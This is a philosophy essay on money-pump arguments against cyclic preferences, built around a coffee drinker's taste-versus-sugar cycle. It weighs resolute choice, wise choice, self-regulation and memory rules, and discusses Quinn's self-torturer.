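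The main argument for separability is that the drinker can't change which options she had in the past, so it is hard to see why they should count in favour of a cup of coffee she likes less than the one on offer. Opponents can correctly answer that people who reject separability avoid paying the trader, but this shows only that rejecting it is beneficial. Thoma imagines a demon who severely punishes people for having certain preferences. These people would have good reason to get rid of those preferences, even if nothing else was wrong with the preferences. Similarly, a drinker at node 1 might have good reason to want to be someone who keeps A at node 3, though keeping A might still be irrational.

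Gauthier would deny that the cases are alike, because on his view an act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. He needs this link, but the drinker's cyclic preferences make it hard for him to use. At node 3, as at node 1, she can ask why she should follow a procedure that gives her A when the resolute plan for C would have given her a cup she prefers. A drinker following the plan for C could make the same complaint in favour of B. A defender of plans can reply that a resolution need only be better than having none, but then has to explain why a procedure that is not the best by the drinker's own preferences can make it rational to act against them.

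Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Those who judge each act by what it can still achieve will find the pragmatic case irrelevant at node 3, and those who judge whole policies will think that separability ignores what matters. But the case for separability is stronger for the drinker than for the farmer, because the farmer harms someone if he breaks his word.

### Can earlier and later selves cooperate?

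In a 1998 paper, McClennen tried to extend the farmers' case to a single person's successive selves, or time-slices, who can all gain by cooperating. Thoma discusses his proposal with an example. Before her coffee break, a woman would most like to watch one episode of a show, and would rather watch none than two. After one episode she will want a second, but later she will return to her original preferences. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every stage she would rather have watched one episode than none.

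Thoma (2018), in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality*, describes why such cases are puzzling. The person seems to do better by her own standards if she resists temptation, but resisting means acting against the preferences she has at the time. McClennen answers that every self is better off if the person stops after one episode than under sophistication, so each self has a reason to do her part. He also suggests that a full theory would include an account of how the selves should divide the gains fairly.

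Thoma rejects the analogy, whichever way we understand the selves. If they are separate, successive agents, the self who has to switch off the television never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field unasked. It might be nice of him to return the favour, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't. If the selves are stages of one person, her new preferences replace her old ones. Similarly, a farmer who had promised to help his neighbour would have no reason to insist on helping if the neighbour now preferred to work alone.

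Thoma's objections concern people whose preferences change, so they don't automatically apply to the coffee drinker. Her point about agreement does apply, because if the drinker's self at node 3 is really a separate agent, that self had no say in the plan. Her point about old preferences doesn't apply, because the drinker's preferences haven't changed.

But this weakens the cooperative argument. In the television case, a second episode would disappoint the earlier self. In the coffee case, every earlier self prefers C to A, so the self at node 3 gives them all something they prefer by breaking the plan. She has taken advantage of the plan, since without it she would have paid for A−, but she hasn't let anyone down. So she doesn't seem to have an obligation like the early farmer's obligation to help his neighbour.

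In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold accounts for cooperation over time without requiring a promise between selves. She treats a person as a team whose members act at different moments, and explains willpower by team reasoning, in which each member asks what the team should do and then does her part. Team reasoning still doesn't settle which cup the drinker should aim for, though, because the team has her cyclic preferences. Its members can agree to rule out A−, but for each remaining cup there is another they prefer.

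### Local rationality

Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen and the critics of cyclic preferences. He suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, meaning that we should judge each decision by the beliefs and values the person has when she makes it. Her power to control her later decisions is one of the facts she has to consider, so which choice is rational may depend on whether she thinks she can hold herself to a plan. But she can be rational without having that power.

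People are resolute to different degrees. According to Rabinowicz, resoluteness tends to be stronger over short periods than over long ones, people can improve it by training, and some of the variation may be genetic. He considers it well worth having and accepts that people who make plans and act on them need some of it. They don't need much, and someone who lacks it can still be rational in everything she decides.

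On this view, the drinker who pays at node 1 because she correctly predicts that she would take C at node 3 makes no mistake. She also wouldn't be making a mistake if she reached node 3 and took C. Local rationality doesn't obviously support the drinker who keeps A, however, because if she still values C more at that moment, her values favour taking C, as separability implies. Rabinowicz can most easily approve of keeping A if her plan has changed her values, which is how he reads McClennen.

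Rabinowicz therefore disagrees with Gustafsson mainly about node 1. Gustafsson also says that paying for A− seems rational given the drinker's preferences, but he concludes that the preferences are at fault. Rabinowicz thinks that individually rational decisions can lead to a sure loss even when the preferences are not at fault, as in his example of the married couple.

### The couple and the trader

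In the version of the pump Rabinowicz describes, the couple make all three swaps. They could avoid this in the Standard pump by looking ahead, so the Upfront pump is a better test. Suppose the wife prefers C to A, A to A−, and A− to B. The husband likes A best, then B, then C, and cares enough about money to prefer A to A−. Neither has cyclic preferences. The wife decides at nodes 1 and 3 and the husband at node 2, and each knows the other's preferences.

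| Node | Who decides | The real choice, given what comes later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wife | C or A | C |
| 2 | Husband | B now, or C later | B |
| 1 | Wife | A− now, or B later | A− |

The couple pay a cent to keep the coffee they already had, although both would rather have kept it for free. Either of them could have prevented this by deciding alone. The wife would have refused the first two offers and taken C, and the husband would have refused all three and kept A.

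They could also avoid the loss if the wife could convincingly promise to keep A at node 3. The husband would then refuse B, and the wife, knowing this, would refuse A−. At node 3 she would, like the early farmer, want to break a promise from which she had already benefited. If she did, her husband would get the cup he likes least. The resolute drinker faces the same offers but has no one else to consider.

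Rabinowicz also describes a couple who lose money because they disagree about probabilities. We can use the figures from his example of a single person whose opinions change over time. Let H be some claim whose truth will later become known. The wife thinks there is a one in five chance that her husband gives H a probability of ½. If he does, she thinks he is too sceptical, and that the real probability is ¾. A bookmaker offers them three bets:

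- The wife pays 1 and gets 5 if her husband's probability for H turns out to be ½.
- The wife pays 15 and gets 20 if H is true. She gets her 15 back if her husband's probability isn't ½.
- If his probability is ½, the husband receives 10 and has to pay 20 if H is true.

The person who takes each bet considers it fair. The wife's bets are worth 5 × ⅕ = 1 and 20 × ¾ = 15 to her, and the husband expects to pay out 20 × ½ = 10. Together, the bets cost the couple 1 whatever happens.

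| What happens | Wife's first bet | Wife's second bet | Husband's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His probability isn't ½ | −1 | 0 | Not offered | −1 |
| It is ½ and H is true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| It is ½ and H is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |

Both couples lose because they share their money but decide separately. Rabinowicz grants that they would do well to coordinate, but denies that either partner is irrational if they don't. He thinks much the same is true of one person at different times.

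Rabinowicz treats simultaneous decisions differently from decisions made over time. We expect a rational person to control everything she decides at one moment, so if a bookmaker could sell her a package of bets that was bound to lose, this would prove her irrational. But following Schick, he thinks this isn't a serious danger, because anyone with a little logical insight would avoid it. Even if she thought each bet fair by itself, she would add them up, see that the package must lose, and refuse it. He concludes that exploitation over time is a serious danger but doesn't prove irrationality.

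### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the drinker's selves

Hedden's comparison of the money pump with a Prisoner's Dilemma fits his general view, time-slice rationality. Thoma describes this view as the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's attitudes and choices at one time. On this view, rationality does not also require that her choices at different times fit together well.

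Gustafsson sets out the dilemma with two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same time. Here the letters stand for the game's outcomes, which the players rank differently from how the coffee drinker ranks them.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | A | C |
| Row defects | B | A− |

Row's preferences are B ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ C, and Column's are C ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ B. If Column cooperates, Row gets B by defecting and A by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets A− by defecting and C by cooperating. In both cases Row does better by defecting, and the same is true of Column. So both defect and get A−, although both prefer A.

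Gustafsson answers that the dilemma requires players with different preferences. We can check this by giving Column the same preferences as Row. If Row defects, Column will now cooperate, and they get B, which both like best.

This answer is persuasive about conflict, but having the same preferences helps the drinker's selves less than it helps two players like Row. The selves can't coordinate because their shared preferences are cyclic, which leaves them without a favourite outcome to aim for, unlike Row and his double. They all prefer A to A−, but they also all prefer C to A, so their plan to keep A fails at node 3.

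Hedden or Rabinowicz could reply that separate decisions are also to blame, since a drinker who settled everything in one decision would be very unlikely to pick A−. The loss does require both the cycle and separate decisions. But people who rank the cups in the order A, B, C or C, B, A can decide separately at every node and lose nothing, so someone who sees nothing wrong with deciding separately has good reason to blame the cycle.

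### Could she have kept A?

Sobel, Seidenfeld and Buchak object that the drinker couldn't have secured A, which would mean she did nothing wrong at node 1. A person can secure an outcome at a node if she can make sure there that she will get it. The drinker can secure A− by paying the cent, but she can't secure A, because she can't make her later self turn down C.

Gustafsson adopts Steele's reply that the money-pump argument is a criticism of the structure of the drinker's preferences, not of her choice at node 1. That structure is why she can't secure A. If she preferred A to C, she could count on her later self to keep A.

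The wife in the Upfront pump can't secure A at node 1 either, partly because her husband will decide at node 2, and her preferences aren't cyclic. So being unable to secure an outcome doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with a person's preferences. Steele's reply works for the drinker because she makes every decision herself and expects to keep the same preferences, so little except the cycle can explain why she can't rely on herself.

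Defenders of cyclic preferences also can't use both this objection and resolute choice to defend the same person. If the drinker can keep to a plan, she can secure A at node 1 and has no excuse for paying. If she can't secure A, that is because she wouldn't keep to the plan. Rabinowicz can use resolute choice to defend people who can control their later choices, and the objection to defend those who can't.

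### Desires behind the preferences

Bratman and Gustafsson assume that the drinker's preference for C determines what serves her ends at node 3. Thoma questions this. She thinks that people's basic desires are for simpler things, such as a sweet taste, less sugar and more money, and that a preference between complete outcomes summarizes these desires. Such a preference can summarize them badly, and several different preferences may summarize them equally well.

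Her account explains why paying for A is a mistake in a way that comparing preferences couldn't. She proposes that it is irrational to make a series of choices that leaves one with less of something one desires, and no compensating gain, than another series one could have chosen. On her view, this holds only if some series avoids such waste and, at each choice in it, one's desires about the outcomes still available support that choice.

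Whether the drinker meets this condition depends on node 3. Her desire for less sugar supports keeping A, and her desire for sweetness supports taking C. If those desires don't determine how much weight each should have, a ranking that puts A first could summarise them as well as her actual preferences do. She could then keep A despite preferring C and still do well by her desires, and her preferences would remain cyclic. Thoma finds a similar view in Tenenbaum and Raffman's work on Quinn's self-torturer. They think his cyclic preferences are reasonable, but that he is rationally required to act against them at some point before he ends up in agony.

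This is the most promising defence of acting against a preference, because it doesn't require the drinker to care about an old decision for its own sake. But it works only if there is more than one good way to summarise her desires. The coffee drinker, as described, always puts taste first when she can notice a difference. If that priority is part of what she wants, her desires favour C at node 3, and Gustafsson's objection stands. The defence is stronger for the tenant who compares flats by counting criteria, since the criteria could reasonably have different weights. Gustafsson would still object, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options in a certain way when one compares them, and the tenant does rank them in that way.

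Thoma thinks the best case against cyclic preferences treats preferences as dispositions to choose. People who want these dispositions to stay the same over time and across situations have a reason to avoid cycles, because someone with cyclic preferences can escape the money pump only by making an exception to them or temporarily changing them. A drinker who keeps A at node 3 but would swap it for C in the café chooses differently between the same two cups, which counts against her if she wants to choose consistently. If she doesn't mind the inconsistency, Thoma sees nothing in her other desires that requires her to give up the cycle.

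## Are there policies that escape without full resoluteness?

The plan to keep A in the Upfront Money Pump works only if the drinker can turn down C at the last offer. Three less demanding policies might protect a drinker who can't rely on herself to do that. Wise choice means picking the best plan she has the self-control to carry out. Self-regulation means not taking any step that leads to a result she would have rejected at the outset. A memory rule requires only that she remember what she has already passed up.

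### Wise choice

Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) proposed a policy called wise choice for people whose preferences conflict with expected utility theory. Rabinowicz argued that one person could both look ahead and adjust their preferences to a plan, which McClennen and Machina, among others, had thought incompatible.

A wise drinker discards any plan in the tree that she would not carry out if she adopted it. She then lists the cups that the remaining plans lead to and adopts a plan for a choiceworthy cup on that list.

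A sophisticated drinker also predicts her later choices, but she assumes separability. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, explains that wise choice requires neither this assumption nor the one behind resolute choice, that facing a problem in steps makes no difference to its solution. The wise drinker still reasons back from the last node. For each node, she considers what she now prefers, supposing that she will be in that situation, and she can include the plan she has adopted in what she supposes.

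The table applies wise choice to the Upfront pump. She is already facing the first offer, so she needs to predict only what she would do at the second and third.

| What she can rely on herself to do | Cups she can plan for | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out any plan | A, A−, B, C | A, B or C |
| Turn down C at the last offer, if she planned from the start to keep A | A, A−, B | A |
| Pass up B at the second offer, if she planned from the start to take C | A−, B, C | A−, B or C |
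| Nothing that goes against her preferences at the time | A−, B | A− |

She chooses as a resolute drinker would in the top row and as a sophisticated drinker would in the bottom row. The same is true in the other two pumps. Without self-control, she ends up with C in the Standard pump and A− in the pump with repeated offers.

With the self-control in the second row, she doesn't need a special choice rule, because she prefers A to both of the other cups. In the third row, her three possible cups form a cycle, since she prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excluded A− from the full list only because A was on it. Now that she can't count on keeping A, the rule permits all three cups, so she may still pay the cent. A resolution that survives the second offer but not the third therefore doesn't guarantee that she will escape. This case is realistic, because Rabinowicz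 thinks that self-control tends to be stronger over short periods.

A wise drinker also doesn't need to trust her future rationality. If she expects to choose badly later, she can take that into account like any other prediction. The objection that a person would lose trust in herself after an irrational move therefore doesn't apply to her, although her behaviour in the pump with repeated offers is harder to predict as a result.

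Wise choice guides how the drinker uses the self-control she has, but doesn't explain how she can rationally keep A at node 3 while preferring C. Whichever explanation she gives, she faces the objections to that account of resoluteness. Rabinowicz also considers whether wise choice can be reduced to sophisticated choice applied to a redescribed problem, and concludes that it can, but with drawbacks and limits. One could attempt the reduction by including the adopted plan in the description of each outcome, but then Gustafsson could ask again why the drinker should care about a past decision.

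### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed proposed the policy of self-regulation in a 2017 paper on cyclic preferences. As Gustafsson explains it, the drinker first asks which cups she would choose if she could pick directly from all the cups her available plans lead to. She then avoids, if she can, any option that might lead to a cup she would not have picked, given the later choices that are rationally permitted.

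In the Upfront pump, she would choose as follows if she used the Uncovered-Choice Rule for direct choices and let her preferences decide whatever self-regulation left open:

- At node 3 she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
- At node 2 she could still reach A, B and C. Her choice rule permits all three, so self-regulation excludes nothing. She would take B, which she prefers to the C she would otherwise end up with.
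- At node 1 she can reach A, A−, B and C, and her choice rule excludes A−. Paying the cent would give her A−, while refusing leads to B. She therefore refuses.

She also avoids paying in the pump with repeated offers. If she accepted the first offer, she could no longer keep A and would lose her reason for excluding A−. She would then go on to A−, as a sophisticated drinker would. She foresees this at node 1, while A is still on her list, so she refuses the first offer, accepts the next two and ends with B. In the Standard pump she takes C and stops.

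Self-regulation takes less willpower than a plan to keep A. The agent has to act against her preferences only at the first offer, when she passes up an outcome she prefers to the one she expects. The policy is also compatible with separability, because at each node she considers only what she can still reach. But in two of the three pumps she ends with B, which she likes less than the A she started with.

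Gustafsson objects that his argument for paying in the Upfront pump also applies to an agent who self-regulates. If his proof by contradiction is sound, self-regulation saves her a cent by making her act irrationally.

One of Ahmed's two replies is that self-regulating people with cyclic preferences still avoid exploitation, even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether rational preferences can be cyclic, not whether people with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation.

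Ahmed's other reply challenges the proof. He suggests that a person should take her later choices as given and choose an option whose result she would have picked from the results of all her available plans. At node 1 that favours refusing and ending with B, although she prefers A− to B. Gustafsson answers that this principle is basically self-regulation, so it assumes what Ahmed needs to show. He adds that the principle is compatible with backward induction for people whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory. If she ranked the cups without a cycle, either method would lead her to her favourite, but because her preferences are cyclic, the two methods recommend different options here.

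Ahmed could fairly complain that the proof also assumes something he denies, namely that she should decide between A− and B by her preference between those two. But his alternative has an odd consequence. If a café had only A− and B left, she would take A−. At node 1 she refuses A− because she could have A instead, even though she is certain that refusing it will get her B.

Gustafsson finds a similar idea in an earlier paper, Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001). It formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and shows that behaviour can be invulnerable even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. This result supports Ahmed's first reply, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour is rational.

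### Pumps for people who regulate themselves

Self-regulation protects the drinker only if at least one of her options leads to a cup she would have picked from the full list. Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump has no such option. Let B− and C− be B and C with one cent less each, and suppose she would still prefer C− to A and B− to C. She first chooses one of three branches, then one of the two cups on that branch.

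| Branch | Cups on it | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| First | A− or B | A− |
| Second | B− or C | B− |
| Third | C− or A | C− |

Whichever branch she chooses, she pays a cent for a cup that another branch would have given her for free. Self-regulation can't help her, because all three branches lead to results she would have rejected in a direct choice.

Ahmed points out that if the agent starts with A and chooses the second or third branch, the trader can get his cent only by giving her a different cup. She may end with C−, which she prefers to the A she started with. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore doubt that anyone exploits her, since it isn't clear that anyone gains at her expense.

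Gustafsson argues that paying for a cup she could have had for free does not by itself show that she is irrational. In some infinite series of trades, even people with clearly rational preferences choose a sequence with a worse result than another they could have chosen, so the same reasoning would count them as irrational too. He thinks that giving an exploiter money for nothing is a separate and more worrying fault.

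He therefore devised the Self-Regulation Money Pump, which uses chance to ensure that the trader profits. Suppose the coffee drinker starts with a ticket that gives her A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. Before the draw, the trader promises to make no further offers if she pays him one cent. If she refuses, he waits until she has her cup and then offers her the one she prefers to it, for two cents. Her preferences must be strong enough that she prefers A less two cents to B, B less two cents to C, and C less two cents to A.

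| Cup she draws | If she paid before the draw | If she refused and then accepts the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A | A less one cent | C less two cents |
| B | B less one cent | A less two cents |
| C | C less one cent | B less two cents |

She would accept the later swap whichever cup she drew, so before the draw she has to choose between the prospects in the last two columns. Both give her a one-third chance of each cup, but one costs one cent and the other costs two. She chooses the one-cent option and so pays a cent to end up with the ticket she already had.

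Self-regulation doesn't stop her, because neither option leads to a prospect she would pick directly. She would rather keep the ticket and pay nothing, but she can't count on herself to turn down the later swap. The policy therefore rules out neither option, and she follows her preference. Gustafsson notes that this pump is BI-terminating, so his argument for the Upfront pump also applies here.

Her decision to pay is also harder to criticise than in the Upfront pump, where she had to compare A− with B, which are neighbours in her cycle. Here, the two prospects contain the same cups with the same probabilities, so anyone who dislikes spending money would rather lose one cent than two. The cycle matters only after the draw, when it makes her willing to pay for a swap whichever cup she gets.

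The same table also gives an argument against her preferences that doesn't involve a trader. Suppose she can either keep her original ticket or always make the two-cent swap. If she compares her chances of getting each cup, keeping the ticket is better, because the chances are the same and it costs nothing. But if she compares the outcomes draw by draw, swapping is better every time. Gustafsson points out that if she accepts a principle for each of these comparisons, she must prefer each option to the other. To keep the cycle at these prices, she has to reject at least one of the principles, though both seem very reasonable.

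### Remembering what one has passed up

The drinker could also look backwards. Suppose she never takes or keeps a cup that she likes less than one she has already turned down or given up. Otherwise, she takes whichever of the two cups in front of her she prefers. This rule requires a good memory, but she doesn't have to plan or predict anything. Writers on AI have considered a similar rule for systems with incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked.

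The table shows how the rule works in two of the pumps.

| Pump and node | She has already passed up | Offer | What the rule excludes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront, node 1 | Nothing | A− for A | Nothing | Keeps A, which she prefers |
| Upfront, node 2 | A− | B for A | B, since A− ≻ B | Keeps A |
| Upfront, node 3 | A−, B | C for A | C, since B ≻ C | Keeps A |
| Repeated Offers, node 1 | Nothing | C for A | Nothing | Takes C, which she prefers |
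| Repeated Offers, node 2 | A | B for C | B, since A ≻ B | Keeps C |
| Repeated Offers, node 5 | A, B | B for C | B, since A ≻ B, and C, since B ≻ C | The rule permits neither cup |

In the Upfront pump, she keeps A and pays nothing. If she also looked ahead, she would have a second reason to refuse A− at node 1, because she would know that her rule leads her to keep A.

In the pump with repeated offers, she gets stuck at node 5. She gave up A at the first offer and turned down B at the second. When the trader offers B again, she can't take it because she gave up A, which she prefers to B, and she can't keep C because she turned down B, which she prefers to C. She prefers some other cup to each cup, so once she has passed up all three, the rule excludes every one of them. This couldn't happen with a fixed ranking from best to worst if she never passed up her favourite.

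She could have avoided the deadlock by looking ahead. If she had refused C at the first offer, the rule would have required her to take it when the trader offered it again, because she couldn't keep A after turning down C. At the last offer, she would have refused B because she had already given up A, and so she would have kept C. But then she would need foresight as well as memory, and the rule was attractive mainly because it was simple.

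At node 5 the deadlock costs her nothing, because neither B nor C involves a payment. It can cost her a cent if the trader has one more offer to make. Suppose that whenever the rule excludes both cups, she chooses the one she prefers. She then takes B at node 5, and the trader offers her A− for it. B and A− are both worse than the A she gave up, so the rule again excludes both. She prefers A− to B, so she pays for it, and the memory rule has only delayed the payment by one refusal.

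When the rule excludes every option, a better fallback is to keep whatever she has. She would then keep C at node 5 and lose no money. This fallback settles what she does, but it gives her no reason to think C is the right cup to end with.

The rule also has the main difficulty of resolute choice, since she still has to act against her preference, even though she doesn't need to have made a plan. At node 3 of the Upfront pump, she has to turn down C because she once turned down B, although she prefers C to A and can no longer have B. The rule therefore violates separability, and Gustafsson could object that the lost chance of having B is a sunk cost.

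### Offers that nobody foresaw

So far, the drinker has known in advance every offer she might receive, as a fair test requires. But as Rabinowicz observes, people often act without knowing what will happen later. Gustafsson mentions Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the victim expects, not whether he knows more than she does.

The difference matters when nobody has planned the series of offers. Suppose three strangers come into the café one after another, each with a cup to trade. The first offers the drinker C for her A, the second offers B for C, and the third offers A− for B. None of the strangers knows about the others, so nobody knows more than the drinker does. But the offers surprise her, so on Briggs's suggestion her loss would not show that she is irrational.

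She may still want to avoid the loss, but most of the policies we have considered won't help her. A resolute drinker follows a plan for the nodes she expected to reach, and she didn't expect these. If each offer seems to be the last, wise choice and self-regulation also reduce to comparing two cups. A drinker following any of these policies takes C, then B, then A−, just as a myopic drinker would.

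The memory rule does better. The drinker takes C from the first stranger, then refuses B because she has given up A. The third stranger wants B, which she doesn't have, so she keeps C and her cent. She only has to remember the first offer and doesn't need to know that the third is coming.

A resolute person could decide in advance to refuse every offer she hasn't planned for. She would then never pay for what she already had, but she would also turn down gifts and free swaps. She would do better to plan for the offers she foresees and use the memory rule for the rest, keeping what she has whenever the rule excludes every option.

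She would still have to decide how long to remember the cups she has passed up. If she never forgets, she will eventually have passed up all three, and the rule will then exclude every plain cup of coffee she is offered. If she forgets each morning, she can trade A for C today, C for B tomorrow and B for A− the day after, so someone who spaces out his offers can still take a cent from her.

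## What becomes of a weak preference once a plan is adopted?

The policies that save the drinker's cent leave her with different cups, and so with different amounts of sugar. Her liking for less sugar is the weak term in her preferences, since it decides between two cups only when she can't taste the difference. A defender of resolute choice may claim that a plan stops the pump and leaves this preference untouched, but "untouched" can mean at least three things:

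- She still holds the preference. If B and C were her only options, she would judge B the one to choose.
- The preference still decides choices that no plan covers. If someone simply hands her B and C and asks her to pick, she takes B.
- The preference still affects what she ends up with. If she hadn't had it when she made her plan, she would have ended with a different cup.

A plan can stop her weak preference from affecting the result, even if she keeps the preference and acts on it elsewhere. Suppose she plans for C in the Upfront Money Pump because it is the sweetest cup, and carries out her plan without revising her preferences. At node 2 she passes up B, although she prefers it to C. On her way home she stops at a café that has only B and C left, and she takes B. So she still prefers less sugar, and she acts on that preference when she has no plan. But in the pump she ended up with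 three lumps, the most of any cup. Someone with the same sweet tooth who didn't care about her sugar intake could have made the same plan for the same reason. The weak preference's only effect in the pump was to make the plan harder to follow at node 2.

This is less surprising if, as Rabinowicz holds, a preference between two cups doesn't determine what to choose from a longer list. She can then plan for C while still preferring B to C, and we can't infer from that preference how much sugar she will drink.

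Her plans may also cover other situations, and the more they cover, the less often her preference for B over C will determine what she chooses. If she adopted a standing policy of taking three lumps wherever she went, she could prefer B to C for the rest of her life and never choose B.

### Sweetness and sugar in the three plans

The plans for A, B and C can be compared by what each does for her taste and for her sugar intake.

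| Plan ends in | Lumps saved, compared with C | Taste, compared with C | Preference she acts against in the Upfront pump | Basis of that preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two | Noticeably worse | C ≻ A | Taste |
| B | One | No noticeable difference | A− ≻ B | Sugar intake |
| C | None | The same | B ≻ C | Sugar intake |

The plan for C doesn't satisfy the weak preference for less sugar at all. The plan for A satisfies it fully, but then her taste has no effect on the result, because someone who couldn't taste sugar at all would also have planned for A. Only the plan for B depends on both considerations, because taste rules out A and sugar intake rules out C. Even so, B is awkward because it contains one more lump than A, and she can't taste the difference between them.

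The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits all three plans, so something else has to determine how much her sugar intake should count. There are several candidates.

She could compromise by taking B, the cup halfway between the extremes. This treats taste and sugar intake as equally important, although she puts taste first whenever she notices a difference. The compromise also depends on which other cups are on the list. If the trader added a cup with no sugar, the halfway point would fall to one and a half lumps, between A and B, and she would choose A because she prefers it to B, even though A, B and C had not changed. The tenant choosing among three flats can't compromise this way, because none of her flats lies in the middle.

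She could instead weigh sweetness against sugar. Suppose each lump's sweetness adds t to a cup's value for her, and its effect on her sugar intake subtracts k. A cup with s lumps is then worth (t − k)s. C is best if t is greater than k, A is best if k is greater than t, and all three tie if t equals k, so B is never the only best cup.

For B to win, she has to value the sweetness added by the second lump more than that added by the third. Suppose the second lump's sweetness is worth 5, the third's is worth 2, and each added lump subtracts 3. With A set at 0, B is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and C is worth 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. These weights rank the cups B, C, A. But they put a value of 5 on a difference she can't taste, and like any set of weights, they contradict one of her preferences, here A over B. She could use the weights only for making plans and keep her cycle for everything else, but then the weights,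 rather than the cycle, would determine her plan.

Finally, she could plan to keep whatever cup she starts with. She would lose no money, but the plan would give her sugar intake full weight if she started with A and none if she started with C. Whoever pours the first cup would decide which cup she ends up with. Planning to switch to the cup she prefers to her first one doesn't help either, because the result would still depend on where she starts. She would go from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A.

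### Quinn's self-torturer

The answer matters little with three cups of coffee but a great deal more for the self-torturer in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), who earns $10,000 for each of up to 1000 imperceptible increases in an electric current. In the chapter reprinted as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), he may try out and compare the settings each week. The dial then returns to where it was, and he can stay there or move up by one. He can never move down, although at the high settings he would gladly give back all the money to do so.

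Money is the self-torturer's weaker consideration, because it decides his choice between two settings only when the difference in pain is slight. If he never starts, he gets no money, and if he goes all the way, he gets $10 million and agony. To choose a stopping point in between, he has to decide how much the money should count.

Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position, since we like to eat but also care about how we look. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also treats the predicament as common, with acts that each do little harm doing significant harm together. The coffee drinker presumably worries about her intake for the same reason, since one lump won't affect her health but thousands might.

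The self-torturer's trouble is that he may end up with something much worse than he had, not that he is the victim of a money pump. Andreou (2015) points out in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* that he can't buy back a setting he has left, so nobody can return him to where he started with less money.

Looking ahead would give him a stopping point, but strangely, that point would depend on settings he would never reach. Suppose that refusing an offer ends the series, and simplify his preferences so that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 100 apart and the lower one otherwise. From any setting between 901 and 999, he would go on to 1000. At 900 he would stop, because he prefers 900 to 1000. From any setting between 801 and 899 he would therefore go on to 900, at 800 he would stop, and so on down the dial. At 0 he foresees that accepting would take him to 100,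 so he refuses and gets nothing. If the dial went up to 1050 and his preferences followed the same rule, he would stop at 50 with $500,000.

### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point before starting and then keeping to it. The man can look for one in what Quinn called a filtered series, a shorter list that leaves out most of the settings. If he considers only every hundredth setting, for example, he can feel the difference between one and the next, and may be able to rank them without a cycle.

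Suppose the man decides to stop at 300. When he gets there, he will prefer 301, and Quinn accepts that this preference is genuine. He would still take $10,000 for a single small increase in current if someone offered it outside the series. Within the series, his preference for more money affects his choices only up to $3 million. Quinn concluded that rational choice has a "quasi-deontological aspect", a phrase Elson quotes in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. The earlier decision binds the man somewhat as a promise would, even though breaking it would get him something he prefers.

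The obvious objection is that 301 is a good place to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, goes on to 26 and stops there. She has more money, can't feel the difference and prefers 26 to 25, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong, apart from changing her mind.

Bratman argues that a person should keep to a plan if she can expect to regret abandoning it and not to regret following it. If she doesn't stop at 25, he says, she has little reason to think she would stop anywhere, so she should expect to continue all the way to the top. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this may be true of some people, but a rational person has good reason to expect she will stop before the end, because the end is plainly unacceptable. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that she pick a stopping point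 at random from a roughly bounded safe region. If the random number is 25 and she stops at 26, she is still in the safe region.

I find no better reply in Bratman's favour than a practical one: plans are useful to people who know that they tend to slide.

 

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, raises a different problem for Quinn's advice. At setting 0 the man has never lived with lasting pain or with millions of dollars, and a brief trial of each setting won't tell him how the two would compare over the years. He therefore can't know where the good stopping points are, and may not recognise them when he reaches them. A plan that he can revise as he learns more seems wiser than a fixed stopping point. But he then needs a way to distinguish revising the plan because of new information from simply taking one more step up the dial.

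### Stopping without a plan

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer needs no plan. They compare him to someone writing a book, who could always read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish the book, but who would never finish if she reasoned this way every time. They call writing a book a vague project, meaning one that takes many small actions, none of which is necessary by itself. Such a project requires her to work often enough, and permits her to work at a given moment even if she would prefer to read. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

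The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. The pain project permits him to stop even when he would prefer the next $10,000, and the money project keeps him from stopping too soon. He is rational if he stops anywhere that serves both projects acceptably.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also insist that the weak preference should decide isolated choices. Their example, which applies the café test to pain and money, is Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where a self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. He may surely accept, and perhaps he should. Under the requirement they call Non-Segmentation, a rational person must stop somewhere in the series but may take any one of its steps if it is offered on its own.

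They accept that their view leaves the exact weight of money open. They deny that one can always assign weights to vague projects and calculate a ranking. If two projects conflict, a person has to revise at least one of them, and he may not be able to work out which by reasoning about means to ends. On this view, the coffee drinker would decide what counts as keeping her intake down and what counts as good coffee, and then take any cup that satisfies both.

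Andreou also lets the man keep his cyclic preferences. As Budolfson explains the version in Andreou's 2023 book *Choosing Well*, people compare options in pairs but also sort them individually into categories such as terrible and fantastic. The categories can be ranked even when the preferences form a cycle, and it is irrational to choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. The man must therefore stop somewhere in the best category, although he will prefer the next setting wherever he stops.

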